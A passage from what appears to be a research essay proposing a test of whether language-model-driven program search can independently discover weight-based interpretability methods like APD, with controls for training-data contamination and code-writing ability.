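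The two studies are largely consistent. Agents given a fixed score and hundreds of quick attempts can improve on what people propose, though mostly with known methods. Without a fixed score, they can think of reasonable directions but abandon them after weak evidence. The first version of APD was fragile, so developing it required someone to keep working on the idea, which these agents were poor at doing. A search program could partly compensate, for example by reserving a fixed number of attempts for each kind of part regardless of early scores.

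### A test with a model that has never read about APD

If a current language model proposed splitting a network's weights into components, nobody could tell whether it had worked this out or remembered it. A fair test would use a model with no web access, trained only on text from before APD appeared in early 2025. A cutoff some months earlier would be safer because researchers often discuss ideas before publishing them. Artiles and colleagues used the same principle when they restricted their scores to papers from before 2025.

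The rest of the test could combine the remedies described above:

1. The template passes the network's weights, its activations, some data and a function that runs the network with any weights. The candidate returns parts of any kind and the function `run(x, keep)`.
2. The starting program is either empty or an ordinary SAE, and the prompt doesn't mention weights as something to decompose.
3. The score measures how well the parts match mechanisms that researchers planted in small networks. The set includes networks in which the steps of the computation differ from the features, so that an SAE cannot get full marks.
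4. The search keeps a separate ranking for each kind of part.
5. A final evaluation uses networks with different planted mechanisms and several seeds. People who don't know where the candidates came from then grade their novelty.

The search would succeed if it produced a candidate that beats the best SAE on the hidden networks and either decomposes something other than activations or returns something other than directions. The candidate wouldn't have to be APD. One clear success would refute the claim that such search can find only variants, although the experimenters would have made the discovery easier by supplying the weights and choosing which mechanisms to plant.

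Failure would be harder to interpret. If each search had a 5% chance of success, 20 searches would all fail 36% of the time, and it would take about 60 failed searches to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The toy networks are small enough to make this many searches plausible. A model with an early cutoff might also fail because it writes poor code. The experimenters could test this by describing APD's central idea to the same model and asking it to write the program in the same template. If it succeeded with the description but never without it, the obstacle would be finding the idea, not writing the program. A second control could use a narrower template that passes only activations to the candidates. If the wide template also produced nothing but better SAEs, that would be fairly good evidence that the language model's tendencies, and not just the template, were limiting the search.
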